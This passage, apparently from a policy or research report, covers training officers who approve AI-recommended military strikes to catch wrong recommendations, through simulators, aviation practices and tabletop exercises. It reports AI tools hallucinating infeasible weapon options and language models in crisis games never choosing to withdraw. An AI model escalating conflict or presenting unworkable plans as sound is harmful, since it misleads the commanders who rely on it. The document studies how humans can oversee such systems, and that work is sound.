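Software companies often promise that their systems will provide explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the experiments and found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI, but most of the gain came from the advice and explanations added little. Even that small benefit may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The maze experiments described earlier suggest that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. For an approver, the original photograph and its date are more useful than an explanation such as "Military vehicle, because of the shape of the hull."

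*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists displays of the AI's uncertainty and explanations based on examples or on features of the case as having no effect. It lists second opinions and "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they can accept advice, as having a positive effect. Each entry rests on one to three studies, so the list is little more than a guide to what to try first.

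Written disclaimers have a mixed record too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of changing how people use advice from a language model. Only a disclaimer about relying on the model improved people's choices about when to follow its advice, and only on law-school entrance test questions. Highlighting uncertain passages had the least effect on reliance. Neither a disclaimer nor highlighting can replace opening the source for approvers who query their data through a chatbot.

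The results may be weak partly because experiments rarely give people the chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes this argument about a meta-analysis which found that, on average, people working with an AI do no better than whichever of the two is better alone. A training course can tell people after each case whether they and the software were right, which many of those experiments did not do. Approvers seldom get this feedback on duty, where the truth about a building may take months to emerge or may never emerge.

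### When a course makes things worse

In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people who knew a little about AI over-trusted it most. A short course might likewise teach officers enough vocabulary to feel comfortable with the software but not how to find its mistakes.

Showing failures carries the opposite risk, that approvers will trust the system too little. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust dropped sharply after one wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover. The 1997 review *Humans and Automation* identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect a system altogether. These false alarms often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they set the alarm's threshold. An approver in the district where half of the flags are wrong would have good reason to be irritated with the system.

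Seeing an aid fail need not make people distrust everything it does, though. Bahner and colleagues' students distinguished between the aid's alarms and its diagnoses, and Reichenbach and colleagues' students kept checking thoroughly after their trust had recovered. The students in Reichenbach's study who had seen a failure looked at 97 percent of the relevant data, compared with 92 percent among those who had not, and took no longer. The published results don't include how often anyone rejected a *correct* diagnosis, which would be a sign of blanket distrust.

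Instructors can check for both side effects by giving approvers a short test before and after the course. Each test might contain 20 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones.

| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 8 | 2 |
| After: tells good advice from bad | 14 | 3 |
| After: distrusts everything | 14 | 10 |
| After: trusts too much | 4 | 1 |

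An instructor who counted only the errors caught would rate the second and third groups equally. A questionnaire about trust would be no better, since trust and checking did not move together in the experiment. With so few cases, individual scores will vary by chance, so the instructor should compare class averages, ideally against a randomly chosen half of the class that takes the course later. The two tests need different cases of equal difficulty, or people will remember the answers.

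If the class ends up trusting the software too much, the trainees need to see more of the kinds of software failure they missed. If they end up distrusting everything, they need a run of ordinary cases in which the software is right and they can confirm it themselves. Twenty such cases is a reasonable first guess.

### The courses that exist

The best-described public example of such training is GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government and manages the development of Maven's computer vision. The course has one version for developers and another for users. NGA started what it calls pilot classes for developers in April 2024 and for users in May. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* (2024) gives the fullest account.

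The lessons follow the life of an AI system, from setting requirements through data and models to deployment. At the end, students join an imaginary "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses, and deal with concerns about a model over three rounds, each with a plot twist. Everyone taking the certification is asked to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. In 2024 the course was compulsory for staff of the agency's data and digital innovation directorate and optional for other staff, with priority given to those who work directly with AI. Officials wanted to turn the course into a formal certification and accredit other organisations to teach their own versions.

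Anna Rubinstein, who led the work, had previously been in charge of testing for Maven, so the course could draw on her knowledge of how such software fails. But the public descriptions don't give the course's length in hours or a pass mark. They also don't mention error rates for particular systems or practice at catching wrong recommendations. The course may include both, and the agency would have reasons to keep error rates secret. Judging from the public descriptions, the course looks like sound preparation for people who build, buy or supervise AI, but they don't show whether its graduates reject more bad labels than they did before.

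The Army's *Commander and Staff Guide to Data Literacy* names seven kinds of bias, including automation bias, according to Ringquist and Thompson. They want military schools to go further and teach officers not to over-rely on AI whenever training uses it. They worry that officers who keep deferring to software will lose the habit of judgement, even if the software is good. Knowing the names of seven biases probably won't prevent that. Skitka's students did follow fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, but they also learned how to prevent the errors it causes.

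NGA already has a stricter qualification process it could copy. Mark Munsell, to whom Rubinstein reported, told DefenseScoop that the agency has always trained and qualified people to derive precise coordinates from imagery for guided weapons. An examiner can compare a trainee's coordinates with the true ones and measure the error in metres. Testing an approver's use of AI in the same way would require a set of real recommendations for which someone has already established the correct answers.

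## Simulator exercises and the practices borrowed from aviation

An examiner who has real recommendations whose correct answers are known can use some for tests and the rest for practice. In a simulator, an approver can authorise a strike on a school, learn of the mistake an hour later and try a similar case the next morning. But a session can keep everyone busy without exercising any particular decision, so the designers have to begin by choosing the decision they want approvers to practise.

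### Building an exercise around one decision

The US Navy calls its version of this method event-based training. Suppose an instructor wants approvers to get better at noticing old evidence.

1. Choose one competence, in this case checking the age of the evidence.
2. Write an event that requires it. The software recommends striking a warehouse that its records list as a weapons store. The file carries last week's date, but its newest photograph is three years old. A recent photograph, which the trainee can request, shows a market.
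3. Fix the expected behaviour beforehand. The trainee should read out the photograph's date within two minutes, ask for a newer one and withhold approval until it arrives.
4. Run the event without helping. Role-players answer questions from a script, so every trainee can get the same information.
5. Record the screen, the voices and the time of each action.
6. Debrief from the recording. The instructor stops it where the file appeared, asks what the trainee was looking at, and only then shows the market.

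Designers need to specify the required behaviour in advance because almost any decision can look reasonable afterwards. A trainee who rejects the warehouse as a target on a hunch spares the market but still fails the event, because they may not have a similar hunch about the next file.

Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes the simulator exercises the Navy planned in 1999 for six-person air-defence teams. Each 30-minute scenario contained events at set times, and observers noted whether and when the team took each expected action. In one typical problem, the rules told the crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but by then the aircraft might be close enough to fire. Instructors could replay the scenario and pause it at that moment. They led the first debrief,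 and the trainee acting as captain led the second.

The observers had trouble agreeing on scores, so Johnston and colleagues had them settle how to judge each stage, wrote clearer criteria and gave them a notebook to consult before scoring. They also scored planning and action separately, since a crew may talk about warning an aircraft well before anyone does it. A training authority can easily check for the same problem by having two observers score one recording without conferring. If they disagree about whether the approver "checked the image", that criterion needs clearer wording.

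### What the Navy learned after the Vincennes

These methods came out of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme the Navy started after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) draws three main lessons from the programme: combat events should be designed around the skills crews are learning, stress should be introduced gradually, and crews learn teamwork best when the instructor gets them to correct themselves.

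*Critical Thinking Skills* (1998) describes a short course that is probably the most useful part for approvers. The course teaches officers to treat an assessment as a story about what a ship or aircraft is doing, test the story against the facts, ask how far they have had to stretch it, and plan for being wrong.

In one of the real incidents behind the course, a low-flying aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer identification signals. Everything suggested an attack except its slow speed. The air-defence officer made himself look for a hostile explanation. If the pilot was searching for the ship by eye, he wouldn't be flying in a straight line. If he already knew where the ship was, he would be heading directly for it, and if he was searching by radar, the ship would have detected the signal. The only remaining possibility was that he meant to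 fire blind, which seemed far-fetched. The officer held fire and pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. It promptly identified itself as friendly.

Instructors teach this habit by telling the class to imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be wrong, then asking how the evidence could still look as it does. When somebody offers an explanation, the instructor rules it out and asks for another. After about 30 minutes, trainees start to look for exceptions without being prompted. An instructor could tell an approver that the building on the screen is not a command post and ask how it got onto the list. The approver might suggest that the record is old or that the software matched a report to the building next door, and could then check either explanation.

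The Navy tested the course on 60 officers at its Surface Warfare Officers School. Forty took 90 minutes of training, while the other 20 heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. Each officer then worked through one of two simulated scenarios, which stopped three times for questions. The trained officers listed 1.4 pieces of conflicting evidence per stop, compared with 0.9 for the untrained officers, and 13 percent of them set conditions for opening fire, compared with 6 percent. In one scenario, 77 percent of the trained officers agreed with an expert's assessment, compared with 43 percent of the untrained officers. Training made no difference in the other scenario. The trained officers were no less confident in their assessments, so the course doesn't seem to have made them indecisive.

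A longer version, with four hours of simulator training, raised the number of conflicting items from 1.6 to 2.6 among 35 officers at the Naval Postgraduate School. That study had no control group, so simple practice may account for some of the gain.

These results are encouraging for so little training, but the expert had designed the scenarios himself, and the officers were asked directly for evidence against an assessment. They got better at finding it when asked, but the results don't show whether they would look for it unasked in a noisy control room. Approvers need to do that, so an exercise for them shouldn't ask for the evidence.

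The evidence on training whole teams is thinner. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed six teams of five. Two teams learned to recognise stress and help overloaded colleagues, two had the same training and also received a summary of the situation from their leader every three minutes, and two were controls. Green concluded that the training worked, but found no clear effect of the scenarios' stress level. With only two teams in each group, one unusually good team could change the result. Green was also one of the participants.

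### Four practices from the cockpit

For decades, airlines have trained crews to supervise machines that are usually right. Four of their practices fit an approver's job, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-known practice borrowed from aviation is crew resource management, which teaches crews to share what they know. Airlines adopted it after crashes such as the one near Portland, Oregon, in 1978, when a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel while dealing with a landing-gear problem. The captain's colleagues had mentioned the fuel but hadn't made him understand how little was left. Junior crew members now practise stating a concern plainly and repeating it more firmly, captains practise asking for concerns, and pilots check one another's settings. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training in 2001. They found that crews liked it and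 that it generally improved their attitudes and their behaviour in simulators, but its effect on accidents was unclear.

In a targeting exercise, a role-player can voice a doubt, like the officer on the Vincennes who warned that the aircraft might be commercial, to test whether the approver pursues it. The approver would be expected to ask what would settle the question and send someone to find out. There is less reason to rely on cross-checking, since adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

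Airlines also fly full missions in the simulator, a practice known as line-oriented flight training. The crew starts with the paperwork and flies the whole trip, while the instructor plays air traffic control and does not step in, even if the crew makes a bad decision. A mistake made before take-off can therefore cause trouble an hour later, which a drill on a single emergency can't show. Much of the learning depends on the debrief. NASA researchers who studied 36 of these debriefs at five American airlines in the 1990s found that good questions got crews to analyse their own performance in more depth, but that instructors varied enormously in how well they asked them. A headquarters that buys a simulator should also budget for training instructors.

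Airline simulator tests long repeated a fixed list of emergencies, many chosen with early jets in mind. With evidence-based training, on which the International Civil Aviation Organization published guidance in 2013, airlines can instead build sessions from accident reports, flight recordings and observations of normal flights. This is sensible, but it is hard to prove that it saves lives, because airline accidents are too rare for a useful comparison. A targeting authority could build exercises from its own near misses if people report them. Pilots report mistakes partly because aviation authorities offer some protection to those who do, and approvers would need similar protection.

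The fourth practice is flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to give pilots more practice at it. Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, even when they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The equivalent for approvers is to judge targets from the original images with the software switched off. Casner's results suggest that they should spend this time interpreting evidence, not just operating an older system.

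### Where the comparison with pilots fails

A pilot who misjudges a landing feels the bump within seconds, but an approver may never find out about a mistake. Approvers therefore learn less from experience than pilots do, and their exercises have to include feedback on whether each decision was right.

Pilots also share the danger with their passengers. Most approvers are nowhere near the target, so their own safety gives them no reason to check it again. A battery crew is in danger whether it fires or holds fire, and fear may push it towards shooting. Finally, an enemy may deliberately mislead approvers by putting a decoy in a field or a headquarters under a clinic, whereas instrument faults in a cockpit are accidental. Approvers therefore need more than procedures for known faults, because they also have to consider whether somebody wanted them to see what is on the screen.

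### Practising not to fire

Some researchers have tried to train restraint directly. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, had 88 young adults play a Nintendo Wii game in which they shot armed opponents and tried to spare civilians. Participants who were worse at stopping an action they had already begun shot more civilians. General restlessness, such as finger tapping, made no difference.

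According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, the researchers then randomly assigned 57 of the participants to one of two groups, each of which did three one-hour sessions of computer exercises. One group practised withholding a response and the other practised searching for objects. When both groups played the game again, the first group shot fewer civilians than before, while the second showed no change. Biggs told Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015) that the first group also hit more of the right targets, so they had not simply become reluctant to shoot. But they played the final game on the last day of the study, so it did not measure how long the improvement lasts. The game also had at least three armed opponents in every room, which made them much more common than they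 would be for a drone operator watching a town.

Later results are mixed. *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* (Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) found improvements among trained police officers firing live ammunition. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* (Harris, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit in a shoot/don't-shoot task, either straight after training or a month later. Of the 73 students recruited for the second study, 49 completed the training and the first set of tests. The comparison was unusually demanding, because both groups practised spotting armed people in pictures and only one also had to ignore a distracting item. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether practice at spotting weapons helps.

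Practice that resembles the job looks more promising, although the evidence isn't strong. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 7 of 24 people shot an unarmed person before they trained with role-players and non-lethal ammunition, and none did afterwards, but there was no control group. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* compared police cadets given traditional firearms training with cadets taught where to look and what to attend to. The second group improved their responses, though both groups were already close to the maximum score.

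Exercises of this kind suit drone operators and battery crews, who may have to stop an engagement already under way. They would do little for a commander reviewing a target file, who is more likely to believe something false than to stop an attack too late.

### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has been running two-week trials in Las Vegas in which battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets, work with AI tools while developers adjust them. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first trial, held in April 2025.

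The July 2025 experiment involved choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody could review that many in an hour, since spending ten seconds on each would take almost 17 hours. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options and people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's options wouldn't have worked, such as using an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

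By September the tools were drafting whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tools' options were viable. The organisers saw no hallucinations. But the simulation couldn't fully represent the weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Cloud had led the software to make errors in the summer, so the 97 percent may somewhat overstate the tools' performance.

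The Air Force tested AI again in November, in an exercise with members of the Royal Air Force (DefenseScoop, *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, 2025). In May 2026 it combined tools from the earlier trials. One captain said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now complete five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, 2026). Participants also looked for weaknesses in the software's logic and described them to the developers, who sat right behind them.

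The weaknesses they found would make good planted errors. The published results don't show how often participants accepted a bad option. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, came to trust the software after seeing that some of its plans were about 80 percent of the way there. The organisers could test whether such trust is justified by including a few unworkable plans in the next trial.

Trainers would have to plant bad recommendations in the exercises, because good software makes too few mistakes to practise on. If 97 percent of recommendations are sound, a session of 40 recommendations contains about one bad one on average, and roughly three sessions in ten contain none.

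### Realism, time pressure and teams

For most of the skills in this job, a realistic decision matters more in a simulator than a realistic screen. The officers on the Navy's 90-minute course practised with pencil and paper and still did better when tested on a simulator. A laptop is enough to teach someone to compare a label with a photograph, as long as the photograph is real and delay has consequences. A realistic interface matters when the skill depends on it, as when a crew has to know what a "ready" order will do in automatic mode. Final sessions should therefore use the same version of the software as approvers use on duty, with the same delays. If a fresh image takes six hours to arrive in real life and two seconds in the simulator, approvers will learn a habit that won't work on duty.

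Instructors should give trainees plenty of time at first and then shorten it. The Navy's interviews suggest that experienced officers are better at judging how long they have. Novices tended to stop thinking once an aircraft came within the official range of its weapons. Veterans considered the range at which that enemy had fired in the past, or what it would have to do before firing. Deadlines should therefore vary, and the approver should say each time whether there is time to check. If every event is rushed, trainees learn that there is never time to check, which was one fault of the Patriot crews' training.

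Individual sessions show what each person misses. In a team session, a sharp analyst's work can hide the fact that the commander never opens an image. But people can only practise speaking up in a team, preferably with their usual colleagues. In a NASA simulator study from the 1980s, tired airline crews who had just flown together for several days made fewer serious errors than rested crews who had not. Instructors can also disrupt a team's routine, for instance by cutting a radio link. *Training adaptive teams* (2010), a paper on drone crews, argues that such disruptions give teams experience they can use in new situations.

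### Forty recommendations, four of them wrong

A session of 40 recommendations at two minutes each lasts 80 minutes. If four are wrong, the software is right 90 percent of the time.

| Planted error | What the screen shows | What the approver can find | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A building listed as a barracks | A recent image with ambulances outside | Asks for the date of the evidence and sends the file back |
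| Wrong label | A "missile launcher" with a score of 0.92 | A mobile crane in the original image | Describes the vehicle before accepting the label |
| Missing alert | A military truck, correctly labelled, and no civilians marked | People in the next courtyard on the video | Searches the surroundings and withholds approval |
| Wrong advice not to strike | A military radar marked as a protected site | A no-strike entry with mistyped coordinates, meant for a hospital elsewhere | Has the entry corrected before deciding |

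The other 36 recommendations are right, but they shouldn't all be easy to judge. A few should look suspicious but turn out to be sound, such as one based on an old photograph that a newer report from a separate source confirms. In one, a confident colleague should insist that the software is wrong. About ten should be recommendations not to strike, so that the one wrong recommendation not to strike doesn't stand out.

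The errors should come at random points, and other sessions should contain two, six or none, so that trainees don't stop looking once they have found four. Trainees also shouldn't learn the answers during the session. The Navy's team experiment left the true intentions of ships and aircraft unresolved, partly because real encounters often end that way. But people can't correct mistakes they don't know about, so the debrief should give the answers to all 40 cases, including those in which the trainee rejected a good recommendation.

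A single session is useful as practice but too short to measure how well someone catches errors, because a person who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch all four in about one session in 16. Even errors in one case out of ten may be more than approvers meet on duty, where people tend to overlook problems because they are rare.

Planting 20 errors instead of 4 would teach trainees the wrong response to a warning sign, although they would see five times as many errors in the same 80 minutes. Suppose an old photograph appears in 60 percent of the files where the software is wrong and 10 percent of those where it is right. With 4 errors in 40 files, a file with an old photograph has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, so the sensible response is to look further. With 20 errors, the chance is 86 percent, and a trainee will do well by rejecting every such file on sight. An approver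 who kept that habit with a system that is right 90 percent of the time would reject every file with an old photograph, even though the software would be right in six out of ten of them.

A set that is half wrong still works for the short tests before and after a course, as long as nobody gets feedback during them, and for a first lesson in what each kind of error looks like. In that lesson, instructors should tell trainees that half the cases are wrong and that the real system is wrong much less often.

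## Tabletop exercises for commanders and staffs

An approver who has learned in a simulator to spot a three-year-old photograph still has to get the problem fixed. Somebody needs the authority to take the target off the list, and the commander has to hear about the problem before signing. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that, besides training, commanders need time, authority and institutional support to question a recommendation. A headquarters can find out whether its people have these by holding a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through a developing situation in their real roles, with no working weapon system.

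FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US disaster agency, distinguishes basic tabletops from advanced ones. The scenario stays the same in a basic tabletop, while in an advanced one the facilitator changes it by introducing prewritten messages, and the players have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions. The advanced kind suits approvers better because information that conflicts with a plan often arrives after a staff has settled on it.

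### What talking can and cannot test

Tabletop exercises are good for exposing confusion about authority. Three officers may name three different people when asked who can suspend the targeting software if it starts labelling bus depots as tank parks. Staff can also trace how a junior analyst's doubt would reach the commander, or decide which approvals can continue if the link to the lawyer fails. They don't need a simulator to work through these questions, because the answers depend on rules and on who talks to whom.

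A tabletop exercise can't test perception, speed or vigilance. If the facilitator announces that an image is old, nobody has to notice it. An officer can say "I'd check the other files" in two seconds, although checking them might take an hour. A morning's discussion also doesn't show whether someone stays alert in the ninth hour of a night shift. A good performance therefore isn't evidence that an approver catches errors. Testing that requires a simulator or real cases.

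### How to run one

The organisers begin with an objective that the staff could fail to meet, such as getting an analyst's doubt to the commander before approval, rather than a general aim such as improving understanding of AI. Players perform their usual jobs, and the deputies who stand in at night should also take a turn. Someone outside the staff plays higher command. The facilitator describes the opening situation, keeps time and introduces each message at a set point.

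Players should use only the plans and equipment they really have. This rule appears in the *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2024), which CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote for exercises about attacks on universities. Without it, a staff can solve problems by inventing resources, such as a spare team of image analysts. The manual also calls for a no-fault setting in which people expect to disagree. Officers who think the exercise will affect their careers are likely to give textbook answers.

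Observers record the reasons for each decision as well as the decision itself, because a staff, like a trainee in a simulator, can reach the right decision by luck. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells them to note who made the decision, what it was, what triggered it, how the group reached it and what the outcome was. Observers must not prompt the players.

The review starts as soon as play ends, with the players assessing themselves. Observers then compare what people did with the written procedures and trace each failure to its cause. The review has to produce changes with an owner and a deadline. Each change should be specific enough for an inspector to check, such as "By 1 March, the head of intelligence will put the date of the newest image on the first page of every target file," rather than "Communicate better."

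### A worked exercise: 60 targets by six o'clock

The players are a commander, the heads of intelligence and operations, a targeting officer, two analysts, a lawyer and the officer who looks after the software. The exercise tests whether doubts reach the commander in time and whether anyone knows who can suspend the software's scores.

The scenario is set at 14:00 on the third day of a fictional war. The software has recommended 60 targets for tomorrow, and the list locks at 18:00, so the commander has an average of four minutes for each. Under a local rule, one analyst must check each target with a confidence score of 0.90 or more, and two analysts must check each of the others. Fourteen of the 60 targets score 0.90 or more.

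During the exercise, the facilitator hands one analyst a card with the information that the newest images of nine targets are more than a year old, a problem like the one officials described after the Minab strike. Nobody else sees the card, so the commander will find out only if the analyst passes the information on. If it never reaches the commander, the facilitator lets the approvals go ahead and reads the card aloud at the review.

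At 14:40 the software officer learns that the supplier has installed an update. Another 17 targets now score 0.90 or more, although no new intelligence has come in about any of them.

At 15:00 higher command calls and says it wants the whole list by 16:00, mentioning that a neighbouring headquarters has already finished. The commander has approved 12 targets so far, none of them among the nine with old images.

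| New information | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Old images | The analyst tells the targeting officer, who holds the nine targets, requests new images and informs the commander. Someone asks whether other files use the same source. | The analyst tells a colleague, who says the software would have flagged it. Or the staff throws out all 60 targets. |
| Changed scores | The software officer warns that old and new scores may not be comparable. The staff keeps the second check for the 17 targets until it has test results for the new version. | The staff welcomes the higher scores and drops the second check. Or nobody knows who can suspend the rule. |
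| Faster approvals | The commander offers 15 more targets by 16:00 and another 24 by about 17:40, explains that nine are waiting for images, and logs the request. | The commander agrees to 16:00 without saying which checks the staff will skip. Or the commander refuses to send even the finished targets. |

The update is probably the hardest of the three to handle, because the new scores may be better than the old ones. The staff can't tell from the numbers alone whether they are better, but it knows that somebody chose 0.90 with the old version in mind. It can ignore the scores and still use the software's map and files, but players who think they must turn everything on or off will tend to leave everything on. A useful change after the review would be a rule that the single-analyst check lapses with every update until the head of intelligence has seen new test results.

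Approving the other 39 targets by 16:00, as requested, would leave about a minute and a half for each. Higher command may have a good reason to accept the risk of such short reviews, but it should know about that risk.

### What staffs and experts have done in exercises

Most published exercises on military AI cover problems related to approving lethal force, rather than the approval itself. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon in April. The European Leadership Network (2026), a think tank, tried out a simulated nuclear crisis in which some of the information came with AI assistance.

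The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has run exercises closer to targeting, described in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021). In six exercises, 198 experts from 75 countries went through an attack step by step and chose how much human control the weapon needed at each step. The four scenarios differed in whether the target was moving, whether people were inside it and how great the risk to civilians was. But the exercises left out decision-support systems used for planning, so they didn't cover a commander who is given a list of recommended targets.

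In 2025, UNIDIR ran a tabletop exercise at five regional consultations of governments and outside experts. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes the scenario, a fictional conflict in which participants had two months to buy three AI systems, including one to help commanders decide on the use of force. Each participant voted for three of ten safeguards. For the decision-support system, regular legal reviews, access to the supplier's test data and consistent reliability did well in every region. User training was not among the ten options, so the votes don't measure how highly participants valued it.

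In the second part, participants reviewed an incident in which the AI had worked as intended but still caused unintended harm, and then one in which it malfunctioned. They worried that people would depend on the AI too much when time was short, and they wanted staffs to document what had influenced each decision. They also suggested suspending the system immediately after an incident, showing on the commander's screen when civilians are present, and defining figures such as a "success rate". These ideas are sensible, but they came from a discussion in which nobody had to suspend a system that a commander wanted to keep using. The organisers of the European and North American meeting dropped this part for lack of time, so a headquarters with only a morning to spare should start with the incident review.

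Staff officers behaved less sensibly in a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a team that had access to Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. When they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound, but about 30 minutes into the game the players realised that it ignored limits on resources. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

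In an exercise on 1 July, student strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack and forgot about Taiwan. The AI tool Donovan left it out too. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, make the leap of inference that command requires. One omission by a model from 2024 can't support a claim that broad, especially as neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan. The episode does suggest that a staff shouldn't rely on an AI to find what it has missed if the AI has read only the staff's own papers.

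Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but their advice takes little effort to follow. They recommend thinking about the problem before asking the AI, and making models fail in training before anyone uses them in planning. Hauck (2026) reports in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that student groups at the college met during a one-day wargame in November 2025 to check the enemy moves an AI had produced. Scheduling that meeting means the check doesn't depend on someone speaking up.

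### An experiment with 48 teams

The wargame with the strongest design tested whether experts respond to information about how good an AI is. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams as senior American officials. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats were harassing a US carrier group near Taiwan, and the group's commander wanted permission to use a new AI-enabled defence system. The system could pick targets and fire by itself or leave the decision to fire to a human.

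The briefing told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others 95 to 99 percent. It also described the crew as either well trained on the system or mostly limited to basic computer-based training. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations.

That is worrying if it means senior staffs ignore error rates and training records when they decide how much freedom to give a machine. But with 24 teams on each side, the margin of error on a difference could be as large as 28 percentage points, so a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed. Each team also saw only one accuracy figure, and 80 percent may sound acceptable to people who have nothing to compare it with. A briefing could state how many wrong targets to expect per hundred, next to the figure for human analysts.

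### Language models as players

Exercises would be much cheaper if language models could replace the staff. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same wargame. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to discuss their differences. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices.

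A simulated staff like that would be useless for finding out how doubts move up the chain of command. However, these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers expected better models to produce better discussions.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices that language models and groups of university students made from the same menus in four crisis simulations. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, which were current early this year but now all have successors. The models matched the students' choices between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second. With three to six options per choice, picking at random would match the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time, so agreement in the second round was hardly better than chance. This doesn't mean the models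 chose worse, since two groups of students might not agree either.

Models can also behave in ways that would distort an exercise. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders in nuclear crises. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which also uses models as players, acknowledges that such experiments can't replace experiments on people.

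Models are more useful in supporting roles. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an experiment in which a model played the higher headquarters, so one officer could produce guidance outside their own speciality. The model's intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, while those in earlier exercises rarely exceeded three. Longer summaries aren't necessarily better, but a battalion could use this method to rehearse more often.

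The organisers would still need to check what the model does. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that an AI running a whole wargame by itself produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. It followed the rules much better once the designers had put them into a structured format. In the worked exercise, a model could write the call from higher command, but a person should check that the call keeps the 16:00 deadline.

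### How far to trust the results

A headquarters typically runs a scenario once, with one staff, so if the analyst's warning gets through, it may be because the procedure works or because that analyst is unusually stubborn. The facilitator can also change the result unintentionally. In the worked exercise, for example, asking "Is everyone happy with the images?" reveals the first problem.

Players know the exercise is a game and nobody will die. If the invitation mentions oversight of AI, they will also be looking for the AI's mistakes. Organisers can partly avoid this by calling the event a planning exercise and adding problems unrelated to the software. Tabletops also tend to simplify everyone who isn't in the room. An emergency planner quoted in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) complained of dealing with "a kind of blank human". In a targeting exercise,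 this might mean a pilot who never calls back or a neighbouring unit that never asks for the same aircraft.

The most serious gap is that none of these studies checked whether players later acted at work as they had in the game. Until one does, a tabletop is better for finding faults in procedures than for predicting conduct. It can reveal that nobody in the room knows who can suspend the scores, which is a real problem however artificial the scenario, but players who all give the right answer may still not act on it under pressure.

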